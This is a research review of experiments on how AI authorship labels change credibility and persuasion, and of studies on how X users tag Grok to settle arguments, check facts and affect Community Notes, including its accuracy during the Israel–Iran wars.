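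A reader can find a message less credible and still move toward its conclusion, so experiments on credibility and experiments on persuasion may produce different results. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on subjects such as melanoma and antibiotics. The posts were real and, as far as the researchers knew, made without AI. Some participants saw a badge and a caption stating that AI had generated or edited the post. Others saw no mention of AI, or a statement that the CDC had not used it.

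The AI labels lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, where the average rating was 6.12. Posts labeled as edited by AI were rated no more credible than posts labeled as generated by it, so people did not seem to give the CDC credit for using less AI.

A scale from 1 to 7 spans six points, so this drop of 0.18 equals 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is close to the lower end of Gallegos and colleagues' interval for judged accuracy, which is −2.67. Long and colleagues measured credibility more precisely, with four posts per person, and may have detected a small loss that Gallegos and colleagues would have missed.

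Participants who saw the AI labels also learned slightly less from the posts. Their estimated odds of answering a question correctly were 17% lower, which is roughly a quarter of one question at the average score of 6.32 out of 8. Long and colleagues overstate this as a loss of 17% of the content.

Another group read all four posts before seeing a notice that news reports had found the CDC using AI without disclosing it. This group rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than people who had seen a label from the start, probably in reaction to the concealment as well as the AI.

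Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how labels affect judgments of taste. They showed 556 people pairs of passages that retold the same short story in a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction. In each pair, one passage came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and GPT-4 wrote the other. Participants chose the passage they thought better matched the style.

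- With no labels, they chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time.
- With correct labels, they chose it 47.8% of the time.
- With the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage carried Queneau's name, they chose it 61.5% of the time.

The 13.7-point gap between correct and swapped labels overstates the effect of changing one author's name, because the swap attributed GPT-4's passage to a human and Queneau's to an AI. Some of the preference may also reflect Queneau's fame. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those labels only on AI judges.

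Labels may matter less when readers can check the text themselves. One exercise banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. When that version carried Queneau's name, 6 of 33 people chose it, compared with 12 of 31 when it carried GPT-4's. The groups were so small that the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that a human name made people more likely to choose the flawed version.

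In this experiment, the AI wrote the work being judged, but in a public argument it usually does the judging. Someone who marks down a poem because an AI wrote it might still accept an AI's view of which of two human poems is better.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling AI-generated images also lowered belief in a post's main claims, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence partly because a camera recorded the scene, so learning that AI made an image removes a reason to believe it. An argument's logic doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, although readers may still rely on the author for facts they can't check.

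### When the AI seems to have no side

Partisans often see balanced news coverage as biased against them, a tendency researchers call the hostile media effect. This perception can depend more on the supposed author than on the words. In a 2006 experiment by Gunther and Liebhart, partisans on genetically modified food saw strong bias in an article attributed to a journalist, but not in the same article attributed to a student.

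*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) tested whether an AI byline makes readers less likely to see an article as biased against their side. In two experiments in autumn 2022, 408 and 789 Americans read the same article about gun regulation, which gave three arguments for regulation and three against. The article appeared to come from *USA Today*, and its byline named a journalist called Charlie Miller, an AI called JAMIE, or both.

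Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how biased the author was against their position. Compared with the journalist's byline, the AI byline lowered this rating by 0.53 points in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The joint byline did not significantly lower the rating overall in either experiment.

The researchers expected the largest effect among people who already liked AI, but found none in that group. The AI byline reduced perceived bias only among people with negative or moderate views of AI, by up to 0.80 points in the first experiment. The researchers suggest that these people had low expectations of an AI journalist, which the article exceeded. Few people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT in autumn 2022, so if the researchers are right, the effect might shrink as people get used to competent AI writing. The researchers also dropped roughly a fifth of the participants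 they had recruited, mainly for failing a check on who had written the article.

The measure may not reflect trust in the article. One question asked whether an author "who opposes gun regulations" had written it. A reader could answer no because they doubt that software has a position on guns, without trusting the article any more. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, another experiment on political news, found that participants saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but expressed more trust in the human ones.

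*How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views*, by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, reports four experiments with 2,061 people on potentially polarising issues. Participants were more receptive to messages they disagreed with when these came from AI sources rather than human ones. They also saw the AI sources as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. In a 2025 Stanford article, Tormala explains that all three perceptions made people more willing to engage with the arguments.

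The researchers' results and those of Gallegos and colleagues can both be true, because being willing to hear an opponent's case is different from accepting it, and the researchers describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary. The topics may also explain part of the difference, since readers have little reason to suspect a partisan motive behind a message about drug imports, so an AI label can do less to reduce suspicion.

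### When people think the AI is on the other side

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how losing a reputation for neutrality affects an AI's persuasiveness. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a belief they held that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves affordable housing. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the consensus view without inventing evidence.

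Before the conversation, one group saw no information about bias. A second group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A third group read the same warning, along with true details about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Democrats, for instance, read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

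Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by 1.20 points in the group without a warning and by 0.86 points in the one with the strongest warning.

reduction in persuasion = (1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%

The 95% confidence interval for this reduction runs from 16% to 40%. The shorter warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up their belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

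A fourth group read that AI systems may be biased, without being told in which direction, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". This general warning had no detectable effect, so people seem to have discounted ChatGPT's arguments specifically because they thought it favoured their opponents.

This experiment doesn't strictly measure an attribution effect, because everyone knew they were talking with ChatGPT and its replies varied with what people wrote. Those who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which may have changed the conversation. The experiment had no human persuader for comparison, and people would probably also resist a human they believed to be partisan.

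The 28% loss shows that people's beliefs about a particular AI can change how much it persuades them. A chatbot's name could therefore help an argument with one audience and hurt it with another, and an average across both might hide the difference. But the loss doesn't show that ChatGPT's name was adding authority in the first place, because a warning can make people suspicious of a neutral source even if its neutrality was never an advantage.

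### From arguments to bare verdicts

Whether an AI label adds authority depends largely on what readers would otherwise assume about the author. The label can make readers more willing to listen to an argument if they would expect a human author to be a partisan opponent. It lowers credibility when readers value human authorship, and an AI has less influence when they think it favours the other party. The label makes little or no difference when the policy is unfamiliar and the message is full of facts. Of these findings, the gain in authority has the weakest evidence, because that evidence concerns perceived bias and willingness to listen more than changes of mind.

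All these experiments gave people something to evaluate besides a verdict, such as an argument, an article or a passage of prose. Someone who reads only that ChatGPT ranked a certain city last has no reasons to assess and must judge the claim mostly by its source. The AI label could then have a larger effect, making the claim either more or less credible.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the loss. If good reasons weaken a label's influence, the label should influence readers more when a ranking comes without reasons, but this evidence is indirect. A direct test would present the same ranking with and without an explanation, under a chatbot's name, a person's name or no name.

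## How X users call on Grok to settle arguments, and how far its answers travel

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided who would see an AI's words and how those words were labeled. On the social network X, users make these choices themselves by tagging Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, often in the middle of an argument.

### How a tag becomes a public answer

A user writes "@grok" and a question in a post or reply, and Grok's account answers beneath it, where anyone who opens the thread can read the answer. X introduced the feature on 7 March 2025. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a median wait of 2.68 minutes for an answer that spring. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found a median wait of 59 seconds in January and February 2026 for users who asked whether a post was true.

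Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that tagged it from August to November 2025, according to *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026). Wack and Warren note that by October 2026, X was limiting answers to paying subscribers at busy times. Users can also ask Grok more privately through a button on each post that opens a chat.

People in a private chat mostly ask because they want the answer, but in front of an audience, someone who already knows the answer can ask so that an opponent has to argue with Grok, or so that onlookers see the opponent contradicted. Mei and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asked Grok for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time. Others began their questions with phrases such as "am I not right that", or quoted Grok's earlier posts to support a point.

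X users who ask Grok "is this true?" are not always asking a real question. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify 47,899 requests with this or similar wording, and it labelled 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tagged Grok just to mock the person who had posted.

Calling on Grok may also protect users from personal attacks when they correct misinformation. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 corrective replies on five contentious topics. Within 24 hours, 72% of the corrections people made directly had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of those made through Grok had. Users chose how to make their corrections, so differences between the users or threads might explain part of the result.

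### Referee, ally or source of information

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok, dating from March to early October 2025. It concludes that users frequently call on Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in polarising debates. The project's website compares Grok to a referee whom people ask to declare a winner.

In one example, a user asked Grok which of three politicians, Tinubu, Peter Obi and Atiku, it would choose as a Nigerian voter, "considering strictly Competence, Capacity, and Credibility". Grok gave Obi "a narrow edge" because of his cleaner record. The user had stated some criteria, which many people who ask such questions do not, but had not defined competence or said how much a clean record should weigh against experience in office. Grok's answer therefore still depended on choices that the user had not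 made.

The evidence that such requests are typical is weaker than the example suggests. Migliarini and colleagues used software to group the threads into 1,112 topics, then read examples from the threads. The ten largest topics included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and racial disparities. Neither the grouping nor the reading measured how often users asked Grok to settle a dispute. "When did the war in Ukraine begin?" and "Who is to blame for the war in Ukraine?" would probably be grouped under the same topic, though only the second asks for a judgment.

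The paper's own example from the vaccine threads has this problem. The user's first two questions were requests for facts, about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, and whether people have methylmercury in their bodies. The user asked Grok for a judgment only in the third question, which was whether the CDC is a reliable source.

Bobek and colleagues classified requests by purpose instead. They drew a random sample of Grok's replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and matched them with the posts that had prompted them, which gave 169,137 pairs. An AI model then assigned each request one purpose from a list of nine. The five below accounted for about four fifths of the requests:

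| Purpose | Share of requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 36.6% | "Who is in this picture?" |
| Verification | 17.8% | "Is this true?" |
| Debate | 12.5% | "Who is right?" |
| Humour | 9.9% | "Based on my posts, roast me" |
| Understanding content | 4.4% | "Explain this post" |

The debate category also includes a ranking question, whether Messi or Ronaldo is the best footballer. People who ask an AI such questions may want help arguing their own case more than they want a ruling. In *Ronaldo's a poser!* (2025), a small study of online debates about the two players, participants used ChatGPT to look things up and support their arguments.

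The two accounts agree that Grok's users often talk about politics, and Bobek and colleagues found political content in 38.0% of their pairs. The accounts conflict over what people want from Grok. Migliarini and colleagues write that users rarely ask neutral questions of fact, which is hard to reconcile with a random sample in which information requests were the largest category. Debate and verification together made up 30.3%, and some of those requests came from people who were just curious.

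But classifying requests by purpose can miss the role they play in an argument. A user who posts "Is this true?" under an opponent's claim may be challenging it, even though the request looks like plain verification. About 80% of the requests in Bobek's sample were replies in existing threads, where users could easily do this.

Mei and colleagues took more account of the conversation around each request. They collected 41,735 English-language exchanges and used an AI model to assign Grok one role in each. Grok was an "oracle" that supplied information in 34.6%, an "advocate" for the user's side in 19.4%, an "adversary" whose position the user disputed in 12.2%, and a "truth arbiter" that ruled on a contested claim in 11.2%. The last three roles, which all involve contested claims, add up to 42.8%. Within that group, users sought Grok's support more often than a ruling.

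A person who asks Grok to back a view they already hold is hoping that other people will defer to Grok, rather than deferring to it themselves. Among users whose profiles suggested strong political identities, the advocate role accounted for about 31% of exchanges.

These shares depend on how exchanges are categorized. Mei and colleagues assigned only 0.6% of exchanges to the role of "advisor", which covers requests for Grok's opinion as well as practical advice. When they allowed several labels per exchange, 12.8% involved a request for an opinion or advice. The larger figure is the better guide to how often people ask for Grok's view, because a request for an opinion can also be an attempt to win an argument.

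### How often the same people ask

Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users called on Grok only once, and describe its adoption as "widespread but shallow". The figure probably overstates how many people tried Grok once and stopped, because the researchers sampled replies rather than following users. If a sample contained one in twenty of Grok's replies, for example, someone who asked five questions would usually not appear in it. If they did, there would be about a 90% chance that they appeared only once.

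Debate made up 18.6% of requests from users who appeared more than once and 10.3% from users who appeared only once. The one-time users asked for verification more often. An argument with Grok, or with another person through Grok, takes several turns, so counting requests gives more weight to people who argue than counting users does. But the most active 1% of users made only 8.56% of the requests, so a few very active accounts cannot explain the overall pattern.

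### What people ask Grok to check

In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) introduced a public tracker from Indicator, a publication about digital deception. It lists the posts that attract the most English-language requests for Grok to check something, with the number of requests for each post, a typical answer from Grok and the status of any correction by X's volunteers. Mantzarlis treats many "@grok is this true?" replies as a sign that a post contains either viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, regardless of Grok's answer.

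Mantzarlis mentions several news events about which Grok gave users false information, including the American strikes on Iran, Alex Pretti's killing and the attack at Bondi Beach. People turn to Grok in large numbers when reliable information is scarce, but Mantzarlis advises against relying on it for fast-moving news.

Wack and Warren drew a 10% random sample of requests from January and February 2026. Unlike a ranking of the most-questioned posts, which favours big news stories, the sample also includes questions about obscure posts. Of the 29,294 posts in their main analysis, 15% concerned war and geopolitics, 15% politics and government, 8% the economy and business, and 4% sports. The researchers sorted the posts using lists of keywords, and 41% matched no topic.

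Nearly 90% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether a claim was true. Only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic, and slightly fewer were about whether someone had said the words attributed to them. The researchers searched only for phrases such as "is this true" and "factcheck this", so their data cannot show how often people ask Grok who or what is best. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) estimate that fact-checking requests made up only 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot on X, between February and September 2025.

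A user who tags Grok to embarrass an opponent risks having it rate the opponent's post true. Among posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Readers often had little to check its answers against. Only 30.4% of the answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence.

### How many people see the answers

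Most of Grok's answers reach few people. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 44 impressions (times that X displayed it) and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues checked English-language replies 48 hours after Grok posted them and found a median of 20 views, compared with 39,304 for the posts that started those conversations.

Timing and position explain part of this difference. Users in Mei's sample typically called on Grok 7.8 hours after a conversation began, when most of its readers had moved on. These users also had fewer followers than the people who started the conversations. Grok's answers also appear inside threads, often several replies down.

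A fairer test compares Grok's replies with replies from people in the same threads. Migliarini and colleagues did this, leaving out the post that opened each thread. The averages in the table cover all threads, while the last column gives the researchers' estimates for posts within the same thread:

| Reaction | Average per human reply | Average per Grok reply | Grok compared with people in the same thread |
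|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 | 8.3% fewer |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 | 37.5% fewer |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 | No estimate given |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 | No estimate given |

Quotes are the exception, as Grok's replies drew slightly more of them on average than human replies did. However, the two confidence intervals overlap a little, and the researchers did not report a comparison within threads. A quote post shows someone else's post to the user's own followers with a comment added, so quoting is one way for an answer to leave its thread.

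Migliarini and colleagues conclude that people use Grok but do not treat it as a social equal, and suggest that its neutral tone and lack of an identity put people off. The lack of replies may also be because a clear answer leaves less to discuss. Likes are a poor measure of authority, because people can accept an answer without liking the post.

The samples also differ in how many likes Grok's replies received, with an average of 38.8 in Migliarini's data and 0.78 in Mei's. Migliarini's threads seem to have been much busier than the typical exchange with Grok, which may partly explain why the researchers saw so many heated political debates.

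### Why the median misses the answers that spread

A median describes the typical answer, but the typical answer is not the one that most readers see. The replies in Mei's sample had a median of 20 views and an average of 147. Since half of the replies had 20 views or fewer, that half can account for at most this share of all views:

(0.5 × 20) ÷ 147 ≈ 7%

The other half of the replies therefore received at least 93% of the views. Small audiences also add up, since Grok posted about 13,000 replies an hour during Mei's study. At an average of 147 views each, those replies would have had about 46 million views a day. However, the 147 comes only from English-language replies, and one person can account for many views.

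View counts also leave out people who see a screenshot of Grok's reply or read about it in the news. Neither Bobek's team nor Mei's measured this kind of spread, so the evidence comes from individual cases that journalists noticed. These cases show that an answer can spread beyond its thread, but not how often this happens.

In India in March 2025, a satirical account asked Grok, "who is honest, Narendra Modi or Rahul Gandhi?" Modi is India's prime minister and Gandhi a leader of the opposition. The German broadcaster DW describes the question as the apparent tipping point for Grok's reputation in India as a source of information. One Grok post, reproduced by Telangana Today, included the words "The user asked for one name on honesty: Rahul Gandhi." The post based the choice on "public perception trends" and on Gandhi having less baggage over transparency.

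The BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India* reported that Grok had "declared" Gandhi more honest than Modi. This is an example of verdict framing. It omits that the user wanted a single name and that the answer relied partly on public opinion of the two men, which is different from how honest they are.

A year later, in April 2026, Grok gave an answer that supporters of the other side could quote. A user asked whom it would vote for as prime minister if it were an Indian citizen. Grok picked Modi, citing infrastructure and economic growth, and ended with "data over dynasties". The news agency IANS reported in *'Data over dynasties'* that the exchange had gone viral, and wrote in the headline that Grok "supports" Modi's government, without mentioning that the question was hypothetical.

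The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since a voter can think one politician more honest and still prefer the other's policies. The model behind Grok may also have changed in the meantime. But people who saw only the headlines could cite Grok as an authority for either side.

In October 2025, Grok repeatedly made the false claim that footage of a large crowd at a "No Kings" protest in Boston, shown by the broadcaster MSNBC, dated from 2017. The protest had taken place on 18 October. Grok apparently relied on a proposed correction on X, written by an AI, which X had not approved and only some users could see. Screenshots of the note and Grok's answers then circulated widely as evidence that the protesters had lied about their numbers, according to a BBC Verify report that The Alaska Current (2025) quotes.

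Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) describes a post from 19 October that showed an apparent screenshot of the note in a corner of the video. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz accused Democrats of sharing an old video. PolitiFact (2025) rated the accusation false, and Cruz's post later disappeared. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), in the journalism magazine CJR, traces his post to screenshots of the note, so Grok was only partly responsible for the claim's spread. Grok made a rejected or unfinished claim appear to have a second, independent confirmation, when the claim and the confirmation came from the same text.

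### Whether Grok displaces Community Notes

The Boston note was a draft for Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers add corrections or context to posts. Volunteers rate each other's notes, and X displays a note only if people who have rated past notes differently agree that it is helpful. If people ask Grok instead of writing and rating notes, a single company's model could replace a process that depends on agreement between people.

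In a working paper that Indicator reported on in January 2026, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's introduction to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the following three months, requests for notes, the number of contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection by statistically significant amounts. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in proposed notes and speculated that chatbots may be a substitute for them, but said that their data did not show a causal effect.

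Bobek and colleagues studied 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about and reached a different conclusion. After accounting for differences such as the number of likes and replies, they found no significant link between how many Grok requests a post received and whether it attracted a request for a Community Note or a note that raters found helpful. They describe Grok as an early complement to Community Notes rather than a replacement.

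The two results can both be right because they concern different effects. Bobek and colleagues compared posts made after Grok had arrived. If thousands of volunteers had lost interest in Community Notes, notes could have become rarer on every post, and this comparison would not show it. Bobek and colleagues' model also adjusts for the month, which removes any general decline from one month to the next. Zhou and Hou's before-and-after comparison is therefore the better test of displacement.

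That comparison cannot rule out that something else that changed in the spring of 2025 caused the fall. Community Notes was already declining. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The proportion of authors still active six months after their first note dropped from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, before anyone could tag Grok. A projection from three months of data can account for a steady decline, but not for one that was about to speed up. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) names Grok as a possible influence on participation and leaves the size of that influence to future research.

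Later data are harder to interpret because AI systems now write many of the notes. Indicator found that eight AI contributors produced 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The number of notes can therefore stay steady even as volunteers leave.

This may explain why notes appear to have become more common on posts that users ask Grok to verify. In Bobek's data from spring 2025, about 10% of these posts had received any note, and 2.2% had a helpful one. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, the figures were 15.6% and 3.3%. The two teams selected posts differently, so the rise may not be real, but there is no sign that notes disappeared from such posts.

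Notes were still rare on those posts. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a visible note, and the median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Community Notes also cannot publicly confirm that a claim is true, which is half of what these users wanted. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in Wack and Warren's sample were accurate, but X's rules prevent it from displaying any of them. Grok can give users that confirmation, so in those cases it is not replacing something Community Notes already provided.

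Grok also uses Community Notes. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users asked it about a video that supposedly showed strikes on an airport in Tel Aviv. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok began citing a note within about a minute of the first screenshot showing one, and went on to cite it 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic. Some of its other answers still described the footage as apparently real. If volunteers write fewer notes because people ask Grok instead, Grok will have fewer human corrections to draw on.

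## What AI fact-checks do to people's beliefs

When someone asks Grok whether a post is true, the answer is usually right or wrong, unlike most answers about who is best. Researchers can therefore study both whether people believe an AI's verdict and whether it was correct.

Renault and colleagues collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The requests were mostly about politics, economics and current events. Rand, one of the researchers, writes that Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, while Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity.

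Users from both parties asked about Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' posts. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, so Grok did not simply confirm their own party's posts for its Republican users.

### How often the bots are right

Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6% they contradicted each other directly, with one rating the claim true and the other false. The remaining 33.8% were milder mismatches. Leaving those out gives a higher rate of agreement:

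52.6 ÷ (52.6 + 13.6) ≈ 79%

Wack and Warren gave a Perplexity model a sample of posts that Grok had judged in early 2026. When the model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The bots seem to disagree more often about whether a claim deserves a clear verdict than about what the verdict should be.

Two bots can agree and both be wrong, especially if they search the same web pages. Renault and colleagues therefore compared the bots with three professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the professionals' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7%. The professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, so a bot as good as a professional would score about 64%. Both bots scored lower, by a statistically significant margin.

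Grok did better when the researchers used it through its API, which lets developers send requests directly to the model. Rand puts Grok 4's agreement rate at 64%, the same as among the professionals. The public account's lower score may therefore reflect how the company had set it up more than the model's abilities.

A sample of 100 posts is small. Wack and Warren cite figures from the same project based on 188 posts, in which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The rate of agreement among fact-checkers, which is the benchmark for Grok, differs by almost five points between the two samples.

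Agreement rates also treat all errors alike, although wrongly confirming a false claim may do more harm than hesitating over it. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that the bots in Renault and colleagues' research rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading.

### Checking claims in wartime

During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a damaged Tel Aviv airport that received more than 6.8 million views on X. The user who posted it challenged doubters to check it with Grok. Other users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and DFRLab compared Grok's 312 answers.

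Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's answers confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Some answers placed the airport in Gaza or Beirut because of lettering in the video, but the video's only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

If 31% of answers confirm a claim and the rest deny it, two people who ask separately will get opposite verdicts about 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). Neither could tell from their own answer that the other person got a different one.

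Grok sometimes made mistakes even when it cited accurate news reports. When asked about another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it replied several times that the footage appeared real, citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Reports of missile strikes on the city were not evidence that this particular video was genuine.

DFRLab also found a case in which Grok was consistent. A post viewed more than four million times claimed that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, had secretly worked for Israel and was now living safely there. Grok answered more than 170 times that it could not verify the claim. The author had made the same post earlier as an April Fool's joke.

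Grok had more professional fact-checks to draw on in the 2026 war, which began on 28 February with a US and Israeli attack on Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Mentions rose from three on 27 February to 147 the next day. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned the service 560 times in 17 languages.

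Many of these answers concerned a missile strike that killed 160 children and five staff members at a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Some posts said that footage of the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings.

ASL19 counted only answers that mentioned its own fact-checks, so the count shows that Grok could find and pass on good fact-checking, but not how often Grok was right during the war. ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material.

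Evidence from both wars suggests that Grok's accuracy depends heavily on whether a person has already checked the claim and published the result. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the crawlers that collect web pages for AI systems, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

### What happens when people learn which bot it was

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks by language models. The researchers measured how participants' beliefs about the claims changed, and compared responses when participants knew which model had produced the fact-check with responses when they did not.

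People's beliefs moved toward the AI fact-checks by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. For comparison, Glauser describes a study by Cameron Martel of more than 14,000 participants, in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%.

Republican and Democratic participants responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. An average across both parties could miss this attribution effect because it depends on the reader's party. For example, if an unnamed check moved everyone's belief by 10 points, and adding Grok's name raised this to 13 among Republicans and lowered it to 7 among Democrats, the average would still be 10.

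The split most likely arose because people already had political feelings about Grok. Rand reports that trust in Grok is highly polarised, and its owner, Elon Musk, is a prominent political figure. Perplexity has no owner as famous as Musk, so participants probably couldn't infer much about its political leanings from its name.

A split between the parties could arise because Republicans trusted the verdicts more on learning that they came from Grok, because Democrats trusted them less, or both. Only an increase in trust would be a gain in authority, so the split does not show that Grok's name gave its verdicts extra authority.

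He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* that a chatbot's politics mattered much less when it had no famous name. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one that searched left-leaning news outlets and one that searched right-leaning outlets, and instructed each to reflect the matching ideology. Each answer began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and nearly all the answers cited sources.

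The 705 participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, discussed each one with a bot and then rated that headline again. Most correctly perceived which way each bot leaned politically. Participants' ratings still moved toward the bot's verdicts, even when they thought its politics were far from their own. The bot's politics made a clear difference only for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. For those headlines, a politically distant bot raised trust less than one closer to the participant's views.

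In *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rand offers an explanation that fits both experiments. He thinks the source matters most when people are unsure about the content and less when the content is compelling. Participants in Rand and colleagues' work could question the bot and read its evidence for as long as they liked. Someone who reads a two-sentence reply on X has less to judge and may rely more on the source's name.

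### Whether Republicans respond better to AI than to fact-checkers

In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann tested a general "AI" label on 1,450 Republicans in September 2025. Participants used a simulated version of Facebook with 17 posts, each endorsing a real statement by Donald Trump. Twelve of the statements were misleading and five were true. Each post had either no fact-checking label or one attributed to fact-checkers, other users or AI, assigned at random.

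Hegemann's main analysis covers the 1,209 people who liked, shared or commented on at least one post. They engaged with 57.5% of the misleading posts that had no label. Labels from AI reduced that share by 2.3 percentage points and labels from other users by 2.1. Fact-checkers' labels reduced it by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

The AI label outperformed the fact-checkers' label by 1.3 points, although Hegemann had predicted the opposite. It still did so when Hegemann included people who never engaged and when the sample was weighted to resemble Republicans nationally. The AI label and the other users' label did not differ significantly.

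The effects are small. If these participants saw 1,000 misleading posts, they would engage with about 575 if the posts had no labels, 565 if they had fact-checkers' labels and 552 if they had AI labels. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of belief, because commenting that a post is wrong counts as engagement.

In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. In 2019, 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. The AI label may have been more effective mostly because so many Republicans already distrusted fact-checkers. The advice experiments also used a weak alternative when they compared algorithms with anonymous strangers.

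Democrats might respond differently, and so might Republicans if the label named a particular bot. In a 2020 experiment, AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false posts. AI has since become more capable and familiar, and opinions about it may have changed again since September 2025.

### When a fact-check is wrong or unsure

AI fact-checks did not always help people tell true headlines from false ones. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 2,159 Americans that used ChatGPT 3.5's answers about 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

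Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by humans, and some also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks. Others could click to see ChatGPT's answer. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones they believe. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 25% of the false ones has a discernment of 35 points.

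Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points among people who had to see them, but this difference was not statistically significant. The human advantage does not show that people trusted humans more, because ChatGPT's answers were much less accurate:

| ChatGPT's answer | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| False | 4 | 18 |
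| Unsure | 13 | 2 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but this did little to help people tell true headlines from false ones, because even human fact-checks left belief in false headlines largely unchanged. Human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines by nearly 16 points, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of the true headlines.

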